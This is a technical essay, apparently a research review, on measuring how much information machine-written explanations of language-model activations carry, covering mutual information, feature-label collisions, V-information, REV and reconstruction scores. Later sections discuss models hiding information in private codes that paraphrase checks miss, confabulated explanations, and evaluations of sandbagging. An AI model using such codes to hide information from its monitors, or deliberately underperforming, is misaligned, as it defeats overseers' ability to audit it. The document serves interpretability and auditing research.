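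The reader can then run their planned test, such as matching explanations to passages, on three versions of each explanation: the full text, the text without the template, and the template with its gaps left blank. If the text without the template scores as well as the full text, the template added nothing. If the blank template beats chance, the choice of template carries some information, as "Structured" does about whether the text is a chat.

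Deletion is better than substitution here, given what happened when the blogger swapped in paragraphs from elsewhere. Stripping almost always improves the diversity scores because it removes the most repetitive words and shortens the texts, so stripped explanations should be compared only with other stripped explanations of similar length.

### Variety without information

The five imaginary explainers show why variety is not a reliable measure of quality. Each describes the eight passages once, and we count the distinct descriptions. "Constant" produces 1 and "Topic-only" produces 2. "Random-detail" averages 7.3 because it sometimes repeats itself by chance. "True-detail" and "False-detail" both produce 8.

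By this count, "Random-detail" is nearly as good as "True-detail", although its details are unrelated to the passages. The count becomes more misleading with more runs. After 100 runs on every passage, "Random-detail" will almost certainly have produced all 32 of its possible texts, while "True-detail" will still have produced only 8.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found the same problem, which they call template collapse, in the written reasoning of AI agents during reinforcement learning. An agent's reasoning could remain varied across attempts at the same problem while depending less and less on which problem it was. Entropy, their measure of variety within a single problem, correlated slightly negatively with the agents' final performance, between −0.11 and −0.14. A measure of how much the reasoning depended on the problem had a correlation of +0.39 with performance.

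The repair is to run the explainer several times on each instance, and compare explanations of the same instance with explanations of different ones. For the imaginary explainers, the simplest comparison is the chance that two explanations are identical:

| Explainer | Same passage, two runs | Two passages on the same topic | Two passages on different topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
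| Topic-only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Random-detail | 1/16 | 1/16 | 0 |
| True-detail | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| False-detail | 1 | 0 | 0 |

"Random-detail" varies as much between two runs on the brewery passage as it does between the brewery and surfboard logo passages, so a reader can't use its details to work out which trademark passage it was describing. It does convey the topic, as the last column shows. "True-detail" gives the same text for the same passage and a different text for any other, as a reader would hope. "False-detail" has exactly the same figures, because comparing explanations with each other can't show whether they are true.

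Free text rarely repeats exactly, so for real explanations the researcher measures average similarity instead of the chance of a match. If two explanations of the same activation are no more alike than explanations of two different activations, the differences between the explanations are noise. The instances compared should be similar, or the explainer will look better than it is. If the researcher pooled all pairs of different passages in the example, two explanations from "Random-detail" would match 6.3% of the time for the same passage and 2.7% of the time for different passages, and that gap would come entirely from the topic.

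The similarity measure can also cause a small gap. An embedding model may score explanations ending in "a brewery's name" and "a dental clinic" as nearly the same when both begin with the same long introduction, which is another reason to remove the template first.

Comparing repeated runs is informative only if the runs can differ. Torrielli and colleagues took the verbalizer's most probable token at every step, which gives the same text each time and would make any explainer look perfectly consistent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled from the verbalizer's probabilities instead, so repeated runs can show which claims are stable.

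For feature labels, a new run should also use a new selection of excerpts. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that when a language model repeatedly labelled the same feature from five excerpts at a time, the labels were often detailed and specific if the excerpts came from one context, and vague if they came from several. A detailed label may therefore describe the excerpts the model happened to see, in which case a different selection would have produced a different label.

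### When explanations ought to be alike

Repetition is sometimes correct. Neighbouring tokens in a passage often have much in common, and an explainer that described them in completely different terms would be inventing differences. Torrielli and colleagues found an example in Tensor Trust, a collection of attacks on chatbots that have been told to guard an access code. A judge model classified the explanations as being about the threat at 68 to 86% of token positions, far more than on their other datasets. Every prompt in the collection asks the model to protect a code, so it made sense for the explanations to keep mentioning it, though a count of repeated phrases might well have flagged this as a template.

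Comparing copies of a model can show whether a recurring word is part of a template or reflects something in the model. Torrielli and colleagues also studied three copies of each of four open models, with each copy trained to hint at a different secret word (moon, ship or snow) without saying it. They gave all three copies the same prompts, none of which contained any of the words. At positions where the text was identical, the explanations named the copy's own word 12 to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. Someone who read only the "moon" copy's explanations would find the word suspiciously common, but would need explanations from the other two copies to tell that it wasn't part of a template.

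## Measuring an explanation's content in bits

Comparing repeated runs shows whether an explainer's texts depend on the instance, and mutual information measures how much. Here X is the instance and Z is the explanation, matching the z in the NLA research. The earlier definition started from a reader's uncertainty about the instance, but an equivalent one starts from the variety of the texts.

Someone who learns both the instance and the explanation can learn them in either order, and the total uncertainty is the same both ways:

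H(X) + H(Z | X) = H(Z) + H(X | Z)

Moving one term to each side gives

I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | X)

H(Z) measures how much the explanations vary over all instances, and H(Z | X) measures how much they vary between runs on the same instance. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the variation that depends on the instance.

For example, "random-detail" has 32 equally likely texts overall (5 bits) and 16 equally likely texts for any one passage (4 bits), and the remaining bit is the topic.

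| Explainer | H(Z) | H(Z given X) | I(X; Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Topic-only | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Random-detail | 5 | 4 | 1 bit |
| True-detail | 3 | 0 | 3 bits |
| False-detail | 3 | 0 | 3 bits |

No explainer can score more than 3 bits here, because 3 bits are enough to identify one of eight passages. "False-detail" ties with "True-detail" at this maximum because a reader who knows its habit can decode its errors, as with the liar in the chessboard example. An evaluator therefore has to check truth separately.

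The calculation also needs enough runs on each passage. If a researcher ran "Random-detail" only once per passage, the observed H(Z | X) would be 0, because a single run can't show any variation. The eight texts would mostly be different, so the estimate would average about 2.8 bits instead of 1.

### Labels that fit many features

Feature labels are easier to measure than longer explanations. Each feature has one stored label, so H(Z | X) is 0 and the mutual information is simply the entropy of the labels. If there are N features and label a belongs to nₐ of them, then

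I = log₂ N − Σ (nₐ / N) log₂ nₐ

Here log₂ N is the number of bits needed to identify one feature among N. Label a applies to nₐ features, so a reader who sees it still has log₂ nₐ bits of uncertainty. The probability that a randomly chosen feature has label a is nₐ / N.

Suppose four of eight features have the label "plural nouns", two have "singular verbs", and the last two each have a unique label. Identifying a feature takes 3 bits. The labels leave 2 bits of uncertainty half the time, 1 bit a quarter of the time and none otherwise, for an average of 1.25 bits. The labels therefore supply the other 1.75 bits.

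*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) applied this formula to 722 human-labeled features from the language models Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The features had only 235 distinct labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other, which McCann calls a descriptive collision. For example, 101 features had the label "plural nouns".

Identifying one of 722 features takes 9.50 bits. The labels supply 6.65 of these, or 70%, and leave 2.85, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely features. Part of the shortfall comes from having only 235 labels, which would supply just log₂ 235 ≈ 7.88 bits even if each belonged to the same number of features. The other 1.23 bits are lost because some labels are much more common than others. "Plural nouns" alone accounts for 0.93 of the 2.85 bits left, since a reader meets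 it 14% of the time and must then choose among 101 features.

Researchers usually score a label by whether it predicts when its own feature fires, but this can't show whether the label fits other features equally well. McCann proposes testing the label against similar features, a type of matching test covered later. McCann also proposes a correction that takes less work, dividing the usual score by the number of features with the same label. This correction seems too harsh, because it would divide the score for "plural nouns" by 101 even though that label rules out 621 of the 722 features and so provides 2.84 bits.

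Some collisions also matter less than the total suggests. Of the 106 labels shared by several features, 60 appear in at least two layers, and someone who looks up a feature usually knows its layer already. The 101 "plural nouns" features are spread over 18 combinations of layer and component, an average of fewer than six each. McCann acknowledges that a model may represent the same concept in several layers, in which case the features ought to have the same label.

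Other choices make the labels look more informative than they are. McCann treated two labels as the same only if their wording matched exactly, so "promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" count as three different labels. Merging them would remove another 0.09 bits.

There is also a discrepancy in McCann's count. The paper reports 470 labelled features from Gemma and 277 from Pythia, with one duplicate, which makes 746 rather than 722. It doesn't explain the difference of 24, but those features could not change the result much. If all 24 were additional "plural nouns" features, the labels would supply 68% of the bits needed, and if each had its own label, the figure would be 71%.

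### Whether the result applies to machine-written labels

McCann expects machine-written labels to collide at least as often as these. Automated explainers see fewer examples of each feature's behaviour than a human expert can, and researchers choose among their labels using scores that ignore collisions. Both reasons are plausible, but the corpus is a poor basis for the comparison because its features are not a typical sample.

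The labels come from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, in which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) looked for the features that models use in particular tasks. In one task, the model had to choose a verb that agreed with its subject, such as "has" or "have" after "The secretaries near the cars". In another, a classifier had to tell professors' biographies from nurses', after training on data in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The researchers kept the features with the largest effects on the model's answers, so features for grammatical number and gender were over-represented by design.

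The most common labels reflect this. Of McCann's top 15, 13 concern grammatical number and together cover 307 features, or 43% of the corpus. The other two are "she" and "he". A random sample of features would cover many more subjects and would presumably have fewer labels in common. The difference between the two models is also consistent with this. The labels supply 81% of the bits needed for Pythia but only 62% for Gemma, which McCann attributes largely to the corpus having more Gemma features for similar concepts.

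Marks and colleagues wanted to know what each feature contributed to a circuit, a group of features that together produce a behaviour. "Plural nouns" may be enough for that, even if it doesn't tell every feature apart. They warn that labels can vary with the annotator and the task. In a 2024 version of the paper, they reported that the annotators they recruited often labelled features by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammatical patterns. An automated explainer that did the same would produce different collisions from the ones McCann counted, but not necessarily more.

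*SAEExplainer* (2026) provides some direct evidence about machine-written labels. It compared labels for 2,000 features from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Features that point in very different directions should have labels with different meanings. In the paper's examples, the labels on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, tended to be broader than those from the new method. This suggests that existing machine-written labels are often too general, but the paper was promoting a competing method, and it measured how similar the labels were rather than how many bits they supply.

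McCann's 70% describes one unusual corpus, so it should not be used as an estimate for machine-written labels in general. In any corpus, however, k distinct labels can supply at most log₂ k bits, no matter how accurate they are. Identifying one feature in a dictionary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, so 235 labels would leave at least 7 bits unresolved.

### Why longer explanations can't be counted

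Counting works for labels because they repeat, but a 130-token NLA explanation will almost never appear twice. In a batch of explanations for 1,000 activations, every text is likely to be unique, so the formula gives log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, which is the same result it would give for an explainer that wrote random words.

More runs don't fix this. With 50 runs on each activation and no repeated texts, H(Z) would be log₂ 50,000, H(Z | X) would be log₂ 50, and the difference would still be log₂ 1,000. There are so many possible texts that no realistic sample can show how likely each one is.

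Statisticians have developed estimators that train a model instead of counting, but these also have problems. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) note in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* that one well-known estimator can't give a result above the logarithm of the batch size. With a batch of 1,000 examples, it would report at most 10 bits, even if the explanations carried 30. The variance of another estimator grows at least exponentially with the true mutual information, so that estimator becomes unreliable for the most informative explanations.

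### The surprisal of a statement

A simpler approach is to take one statement from an explanation and ask how many instances it fits. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, defines the informativeness of a statement c as its surprisal,

−log μ(c)

where μ(c) is the share of activations for which c is true. With base-2 logarithms the result is in bits. If the statement is true and N instances were equally likely beforehand, a reader can discard those it doesn't fit and keep μN. Their uncertainty falls from log₂ N to log₂ (μN), a reduction of −log₂ μ.

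"The text uses words in a meaningful order" fits all eight passages, so its surprisal is 0 bits. "Trademark advice" fits four of them, for a surprisal of 1 bit, and "Trademark advice about a brewery's name" fits only one, for a surprisal of 3 bits.

The surprisals of independent claims add. If half the passages on each topic addressed the reader as "you", then "trademark advice that addresses the reader as 'you'" would have 2 bits. Overlapping claims have less surprisal together than the sum of their separate surprisals. Once a reader knows that the passage is about the brewery's trademark, saying that it concerns trademarks adds 0 bits.

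A researcher can estimate the surprisal of a statement in a real explanation by asking a judge model whether the statement fits each of 1,000 randomly chosen passages. A statement that fits five has about 7.6 bits of surprisal. If it fits none, its surprisal is probably above 8.4 bits, because a statement that fits 0.3% of all passages (8.4 bits) would still have about a 5% chance of fitting none of the 1,000. This works for statements about the text, but a judge can't tell from a passage whether a statement about the plans of the model being explained is true.

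Surprisal measures how specific an explanation is, not whether it is true. "Trademark advice about a dental clinic" fits none of the eight passages, so its surprisal in that pool is infinite, and the same goes for the ferry company. In a large collection of texts, both would have high but finite surprisal. Denamganaï therefore proposes that an explainer should aim for the true statement with the highest surprisal.

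The measure also assumes a reader who takes statements literally. In McCann's corpus, "plural nouns" presumably also fits the 55 features labelled "plural animate nouns" or "plural inanimate nouns", so a literal reader would keep all 156 candidates and gain 2.2 bits. If the reader knew that the annotators used a narrower label whenever one applied, they would keep only 101 candidates and gain 2.8 bits.

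### Information that a particular reader can use

Xu and colleagues developed V-information to measure how much information a particular kind of reader can get from a message. Their example is intercepted enemy messages in code, which have high mutual information with the enemy's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decode them. The messages are still useless to anyone who can't decode them.

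V stands for the set of prediction methods available to the reader. A method f reads an explanation z and assigns a probability, written f[z](x), to each instance x. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the average surprisal of the correct instance under the best method in the set:

H_V(X | Z) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f[z](x)]

where E is the average over instances and their explanations. H_V(X) is the same quantity when the reader has no explanation. V-information is the reduction:

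I_V(Z → X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X | Z)

If V contains every possible method, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller set, the two can differ. For example, translating an explanation from Latin into English can't increase its mutual information with the activation, but it does increase the V-information for a reader who knows only English. V-information also has a direction, shown by the arrow, because predicting the instance from the text may be harder than predicting the text from the instance.

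The main practical advantage of this measure is that researchers can estimate it by training a model to predict instances from explanations, then testing it on pairs it hasn't seen. Xu and colleagues prove that, as long as the set of methods isn't too complex, the estimate's error shrinks as the sample grows, typically in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

A result obtained with one reader model may not hold for another. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), which uses V-information to compare the representations inside models, emphasises that the result depends on the predictor's flexibility and inductive biases. A low score may mean that the explanation contains little information, or that the model reading it was too weak to use it.

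### Subtracting what a vacuous explanation provides

REV (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) was an early use of V-information to score written explanations. It scores rationales, the reasons a model writes to justify its answer to a question. A rationale can make the answer easy to predict by repeating it, and such rationales scored well on accuracy-based measures. REV therefore measures what a rationale adds beyond a vacuous one, which only combines the question and answer into a sentence. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", the vacuous rationale is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."

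For a question x, answer y, rationale r and vacuous rationale b,

REV(x, y, r) = log g[r, b](y) − log g′[b](y)

The researchers trained two versions of the language model T5 Large, g and g′, to predict the answer. g reads both rationales, while g′ reads only the vacuous one. If g′ gives the answer a probability of 0.4 and g gives it 0.8, the rationale has doubled the probability and scores one bit. A score of 0 means the rationale added no information, and a negative score means it made the answer harder to predict.

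Chen and colleagues tested REV on four datasets. ECQA and CoS-E contain commonsense questions, QuaRTz contains questions about how one quantity affects another, and e-SNLI contains questions about whether one sentence implies another. The table gives the average score for human-written rationales and for model-written rationales produced by three methods.

| Dataset | Human | Model, given the correct answer | Model, answer first | Model, rationale first |
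|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| CoS-E | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| QuaRTz | 1.39 | 1.37 | 1.34 | 1.02 |
| e-SNLI | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The e-SNLI scores are close to zero because most of its rationales follow a template such as "A implies B", which is nearly the same as the vacuous sentence. So REV can detect an uninformative template without anyone identifying its wording first.

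Crowdworkers rated rationales from four sources for 230 ECQA questions. Their ratings ranked the sources in the same order as REV, while two older scores reversed the last two. Four sources are too few to show that REV generally matches human judgment. On a separate set of 250 rationales by GPT-3, REV matched human judgments of whether a rationale supported the answer 80% of the time.

REV doesn't measure whether a rationale is factually correct, and a rationale for a wrong answer can get a high score. Chen and colleagues found average scores of 0.92 for GPT-3 and 0.99 for LaMDA, an early Google model, although GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA only 59%. For both models, rationales for right and wrong answers had similar scores.

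The baseline is also a problem because the vacuous rationale already contains the answer, so a good enough model could copy it and leave the real rationale with nothing to add. Since a probability can't exceed 1, REV can't exceed −log g′[b](y). The average of 1.39 on QuaRTz therefore implies that g′ typically gave the answer a probability of at most 0.25 (assuming natural logarithms), even though the answer was in its input. A stronger model would probably have produced lower scores for the same rationales. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend on the model used and that they tried only one kind of baseline.

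*RORA* (2024) kept the idea of measuring information beyond a baseline but changed the training objective. For explanations of activations, a natural baseline would be the explainer's template with its gaps unfilled. In the imaginary example, if the baseline gave the topic, "True-detail" would add 2 bits, and "Topic-only" and "Random-detail" would add none.

### How the choice of reader changes the score

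"False-detail" shows how much can depend on the reader. Consider three readers who all know the eight passages. The first recognises only the topic. The second also looks for a passage that matches the detail, and uses the topic alone if none does. The third has learned what each explainer writes for each passage.

| Explainer | Topic reader | Literal reader | Reader who knows the explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
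| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Topic-only | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Random-detail | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |
| True-detail | 1 | 3 | 3 bits |
| False-detail | 1 | 1 | 3 bits |

Only the literal reader gives "True-detail" a higher score than "False-detail", so it best represents a person who reads an explanation once and believes it. A researcher who wants to know whether the text contains any information about the activation should use the reader who knows the explainer.

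An explanation can also leave a literal reader worse off than no explanation would. Suppose a reader considers 16 passages equally likely, including one about a dental clinic's trademark. After reading "Trademark advice about a dental clinic", they give that passage a probability of 90% and split the rest equally among the other 15. The probability of the correct passage, the one about the brewery, falls from 1 in 16 to 1 in 150, so the explanation is worth about −3.2 bits to this reader. V-information itself can't be negative, because Xu and colleagues require the set of methods to include one that ignores the text. But *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that its value for an individual case can be negative, and an average may hide many such cases.

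Testing a trained reader on new passages removes some of the advantage of knowing the explainer. The link between the dental clinic and the brewery is arbitrary, so a reader that has never seen the brewery passage explained can't have learned it, and "False-detail" would fall back to 1 bit. But the reader could still use systematic errors, such as the NLA's false citation of a Korean chronicle, because it could learn from other passages that false citations usually match the passage's subject.

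An NLA's reconstructor is also a trained reader, although it estimates the activation instead of choosing among candidates. Xu and colleagues show that when a linear model predicts a vector and is scored by squared error, V-information equals the fraction of variance explained times the total variance. The same algebra holds for more complex models, so an NLA's reconstruction score measures how much information its own reconstructor can use from the explanation, including anything the reconstructor has learned about the verbalizer's habitual mistakes.

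## Testing whether the activation can be rebuilt from the text

Because an NLA's reconstructor works from the text alone, a researcher can score explanations without human raters or a set of candidates to choose from. Anthropic's researchers also use this score to track training.

### How the score works

The test starts with an activation h from one layer of the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale h to length 1, so the test ignores any information in its length. They then multiply it by a constant and insert it into a fixed prompt where a word would normally go. The verbalizer then writes an explanation z.

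The reconstructor is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer h came from. It reads z inside a second fixed prompt, which presents the text as something to summarise. A learned linear map with an added constant then converts its activation at the last token into an estimate, AR(z). The training loss is the average squared distance between the estimate and the original:

L = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²]

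Here E averages over activations from a large body of text, and over the explanations the verbalizer might write for each one.

The loss is hard to interpret alone, because some collections of activations are much more alike than others. The researchers therefore compare it with the loss from always guessing the average activation, h̄. The result is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

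An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. If the average guess has a squared error of 0.6 and the reconstructor has 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.6 = 0.75. For two vectors of length 1, a squared distance of 0.15 corresponds to an angle of about 22 degrees. Denamganaï measured the same typical error for a released NLA that describes Qwen2.5-7B.

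An FVE, like a number of bits, depends on which instances the researcher included. If the test used only legal contracts, their activations would probably be closer to their average. Guessing that average might then give an error of 0.3, and the same reconstructor error of 0.15 would give an FVE of only 0.5. FVE is also measured over a whole collection, so an NLA with a good score can still produce some explanations from which its reconstructor recovers very little.

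After the warm start, FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8. FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each gain of the same size takes several times as much training. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

A high score does show that the text is connected to the particular activation. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) used a related score based on cosine similarity, where 0 is the average match with activations from other passages. The released Qwen NLA scored 0.84, but only 0.27 when Dingeto gave the reconstructor the original passage instead of the explanation. Part of that gap arises because the reconstructor was trained on explanations rather than ordinary passages, but Dingeto concludes that the explanation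 does more than restate the input.

### Facts that a reader can recover

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether training that rewards only reconstruction also makes the text more informative for other readers. They chose five settings where they knew in advance what an activation should contain, and checked whether the explanations revealed it. The settings cover properties of the source text, how the text continues, traits of the user such as gender or occupation, hints in multiple-choice questions, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately gives a worse answer than it could.

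The hint evaluation uses a transcript of about 30 questions, each with a ■ beside one option. The symbol always marks the right answer in some transcripts and a wrong one in others, and the explanation should reveal which. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, point out that what the symbol marks is a fact about the text. They test separately, in an evaluation of their own, whether the symbol changed the model's answer.

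Results on the five evaluations improved during training for all three target models, Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's rise from 83% to 86% on classification, which concerns properties of the source text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the missing information may be absent from the activation or hard to put into words, or the evaluation may be noisy.

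The verbalizer reached the starting figure of 83% by imitating summaries, before it had received any reward for reconstruction. Reinforcement learning typically doubles the FVE from there, so a large improvement in FVE can come with a small improvement in what a reader learns about the text. Similarly, the Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest FVE of the three throughout training but did best on four of the five evaluations, though this comparison is less reliable because the targets differ.

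Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also note that a language model given the full input would probably score high on all five evaluations. A high score therefore doesn't show that anyone needed the NLA to get the answer. They use the evaluations to compare NLAs, mainly to track changes within a training run.

Bazzani and Mossing followed such changes for longer, with NLAs trained on the activations of Qwen3-8B. They averaged results over 12 runs, which used four versions of the training method. Scores on every evaluation improved sharply in the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, some kept improving, including those on an evaluation in which the explanation had to reveal a secret word that the target model was hiding. Others stayed flat, and scores on two evaluations declined while the reconstruction reward was still rising.

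In one of the declining evaluations, Qwen had to answer a mathematics problem without writing out any working, and a judge checked whether the explanation named a plausible technique. In the other, the task was to identify which of three periods a book excerpt came from. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that this information contributes little to rebuilding the activation, so longer training replaces it with material that contributes more. If they are right, an auditor who chooses the checkpoint with the highest FVE may get one that is worse for auditing.

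### Codes that two models share

The reconstructor trains alongside the verbalizer, so the two could develop private conventions. For example, a reconstructor trained with "False-detail" would learn to map "dental clinic" to the brewery's activation, and would rebuild that activation perfectly from a false description.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for steganography, which is hiding information in ordinary-looking text. They paraphrased the explanations, translated them into French and shuffled the bullet points, and measured how far FVE fell. These changes keep the meaning but should destroy information hidden in particular words or in the order of the points. Each change caused only a small drop, and the drop did not grow during training.

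Removing contradictory claims to make the text coherent did reduce FVE substantially, as did compressing the text to two or three sentences. Both changes remove content as well as changing the wording, so the researchers do not count these losses as evidence of a code. They still think a code would probably emerge with enough training pressure.

Dingeto made similar changes to explanations from the released Qwen NLA:

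| Change to the explanation | Share of the score kept |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Hide function words, such as "the" and "of" | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Shuffle all the words | 37% |
| Hide content words | 4% |

If the text contained a code that depended on exact wording, paraphrasing would have caused large losses. Shuffling all the words does much more damage than shuffling bullet points, but this is weak evidence of a code, because word order carries meaning in ordinary English too.

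Denamganaï had another language model rewrite explanations from 60 conversations, and measured how far each rewrite moved the reconstruction. The scale ran from 0 for no movement to 1 for the distance to an explanation of a different activation. The median paraphrase moved it by 0.021, compared with 0.152 for shuffled words. But one paraphrase in twenty moved it by more than 0.25, even though a judge model had found no change in meaning. Denamganaï reports that readers can't identify these paraphrases from the text. Like the NLA, the rewriting model was a Qwen model, so the two could share conventions from their common pretraining.

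None of these changes would expose "False-detail", because paraphrasing can detect a code in the wording and this code is in the content. Even if someone reworded its text as "Guidance on trademarks for a dentist's practice", or translated it into French, a reconstructor that relies on meaning would still connect the dentist with the brewery.

Dingeto found codes of this kind in a controlled setting. He trained small language models on stories made by filling the gaps in a template, so he knew exactly what each activation could contain, and then trained NLAs on the models' activations. One story was about Mia, who was in a forest with a compass. In the explanation, she was at a market with a mirror, yet the reconstructor rebuilt the activation from it very well. The reconstructor was relying on the false details, since changing "market" or "mirror" lowered the reconstruction score by about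 0.1, while changing the correct name, "Mia", lowered it by only 0.01.

Such codes appeared in all five runs that used the standard training method. To confirm that they were private, Dingeto replaced the original reconstructor with an independent one that had never seen the pair's explanations. Reconstruction depended on 53 to 89% of the claims in the affected positions with the original reconstructor, but on only 8 to 23% with the independent one, which still depended on true claims.

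The imaginary explainers show why the substitution works where rewording doesn't. Suppose that half the variance in the eight activations comes from the topic and half from differences between passages on the same topic. Suppose also that the independent reconstructor recognises the topic and any true detail, and ignores details that match no passage. The best possible FVE is then:

| Explainer | Own reconstructor | Own reconstructor, reworded text | Independent reconstructor |
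|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Topic-only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Random-detail | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| True-detail | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| False-detail | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Dingeto's models were tiny and their explanations had a fixed vocabulary, so his result shows that the standard training method can produce codes, but not that the large NLAs have them. He suggests that the released Qwen NLA's score comes from the gist of the passage instead, because the reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2% of the specific claims. He treats that figure as a lower bound.

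### Similar scores from implausible text

Zhang and Turner, whose Carthage experiments tested whether stock phrases survive training, also tested what happens when the warm-start summaries are wrong. They trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, changing only the summaries. One was trained with ordinary summaries, and the other with summaries that Claude was told to fill with implausible claims about what the model might be thinking.

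Before reinforcement learning, a reconstructor trained on the false summaries reached an FVE of 0.33 when given Claude's own text, compared with 0.61 for one trained on ordinary summaries. Reinforcement learning removed nearly all of this difference, and the finished NLAs had FVEs of 0.68 and 0.70.

Zhang and Turner had Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations of 1,000 new passages into separate claims and judge whether each was plausible.

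| Warm-start summaries | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately implausible | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The ordinary NLA ended with about 11 times the other's share of plausible claims, although their FVEs were nearly equal. Its claims also became less plausible during training, while its reconstruction improved.

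Zhang and Turner offer two possible reasons. Claude almost always quoted the passage's last words correctly, even when told to invent everything else, and those words may account for much of the score. This fits their earlier finding that an NLA trained on only the last paragraph of each summary did nearly as well as one trained on the full summaries. The false claims may also follow a pattern. If Claude tends to invent one kind of falsehood for a fitness article and another for a legal notice, a reconstructor can learn to infer the type of passage from the falsehood, as it could with "False-detail".

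The experiment used a small model, relatively little training data and a single judge, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. Zhang and Turner note that the claims of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 NLA are plausible far more often, although its FVE is lower, at 0.61. This is further evidence against using FVE to rank explainers by truth. Results differ on whether confabulation rises with FVE during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that it did in three open models, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that confabulation stayed roughly flat in theirs.

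### Information that leaves the average unchanged

In the problems so far, text scores higher than it should. A reconstruction test can also give no credit for an explanation that is true and informative. Lek and colleagues show this with an activation that is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1).

The reconstructor has to give an estimate u of length 1. Because the activation H also has length 1, the squared distance between them is

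‖H − u‖² = 2 − 2 H·u

If μ is the average of the directions that are still possible after reading the explanation, the expected loss is 2 − 2 μ·u. The best estimate points the same way as μ, which makes the lowest possible loss

2 − 2‖μ‖

With no explanation, the four directions cancel out, so μ is zero and the loss is 2. A correct explanation that the activation is horizontal rules out up and down, but right and left also cancel out, so μ is still zero and the loss is still 2. A reconstructor that guesses "right" has a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. If it guesses "up", the error is 2 every time.

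An explanation that narrowed the choice to right or up would also rule out half the possibilities but would get a very different reward. The average of those two directions is (½, ½), which has a length of about 0.71.

| Explanation | Directions left | Information | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All four | 0 bits | 2 |
| "Horizontal" | Right, left | 1 bit | 2 |
| "Right or up" | Right, up | 1 bit | 0.59 |
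| "Right" | Right | 2 bits | 0 |

"Horizontal" doesn't lower the loss because a single estimate scored by squared error can reflect only the average of the remaining possibilities. The fixed length isn't the cause, since the loss would be 1 in both of the first two rows if the reconstructor could shorten its estimate to zero. A reader choosing among the four directions would find "horizontal" useful, because it would double the chance of a correct guess.

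Something similar could happen with real text. If enthusiastic and hostile film reviews produced roughly opposite activations, an explanation that described a review as strongly opinionated, without indicating whether it was positive or negative, would get little credit. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so exact cancellation is presumably rare, but partial cancellation would still reduce the reward. Lek and colleagues designed a variant called Flow-NLA that does reward this kind of information.

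### Whether identifying a state explains it

Most of this evidence concerns claims about the target model's input text. Explanations also contain claims about the model itself, such as what it is planning, and safety researchers usually care more about those. Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that a reconstruction score cannot support claims about the model.

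They divide an explanation into a part that identifies the activation and a part that describes what the activation does. Suppose the explanation is "This activation responds to words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately ..." The list of words identifies the activation and may be all the reconstructor needs. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news would leave the score the same, and replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class might not change the score either.

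Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that this is a limiting case, since extra words will often change the reconstruction. They argue that the score then depends on how the words change it, so a false explanation gets the same score as a true one if both produce the same reconstruction.

Measurements by Denamganaï suggest that small changes in meaning have little effect on the reconstruction error. One explanation made nine claims about a conversation, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance. A rewriting model made that claim false by changing "trademark" to "copyright". Across conversations, edits like this increased the error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. Both kinds of edit concerned the content of the conversation, so the experiment did not test claims about what the model was doing.

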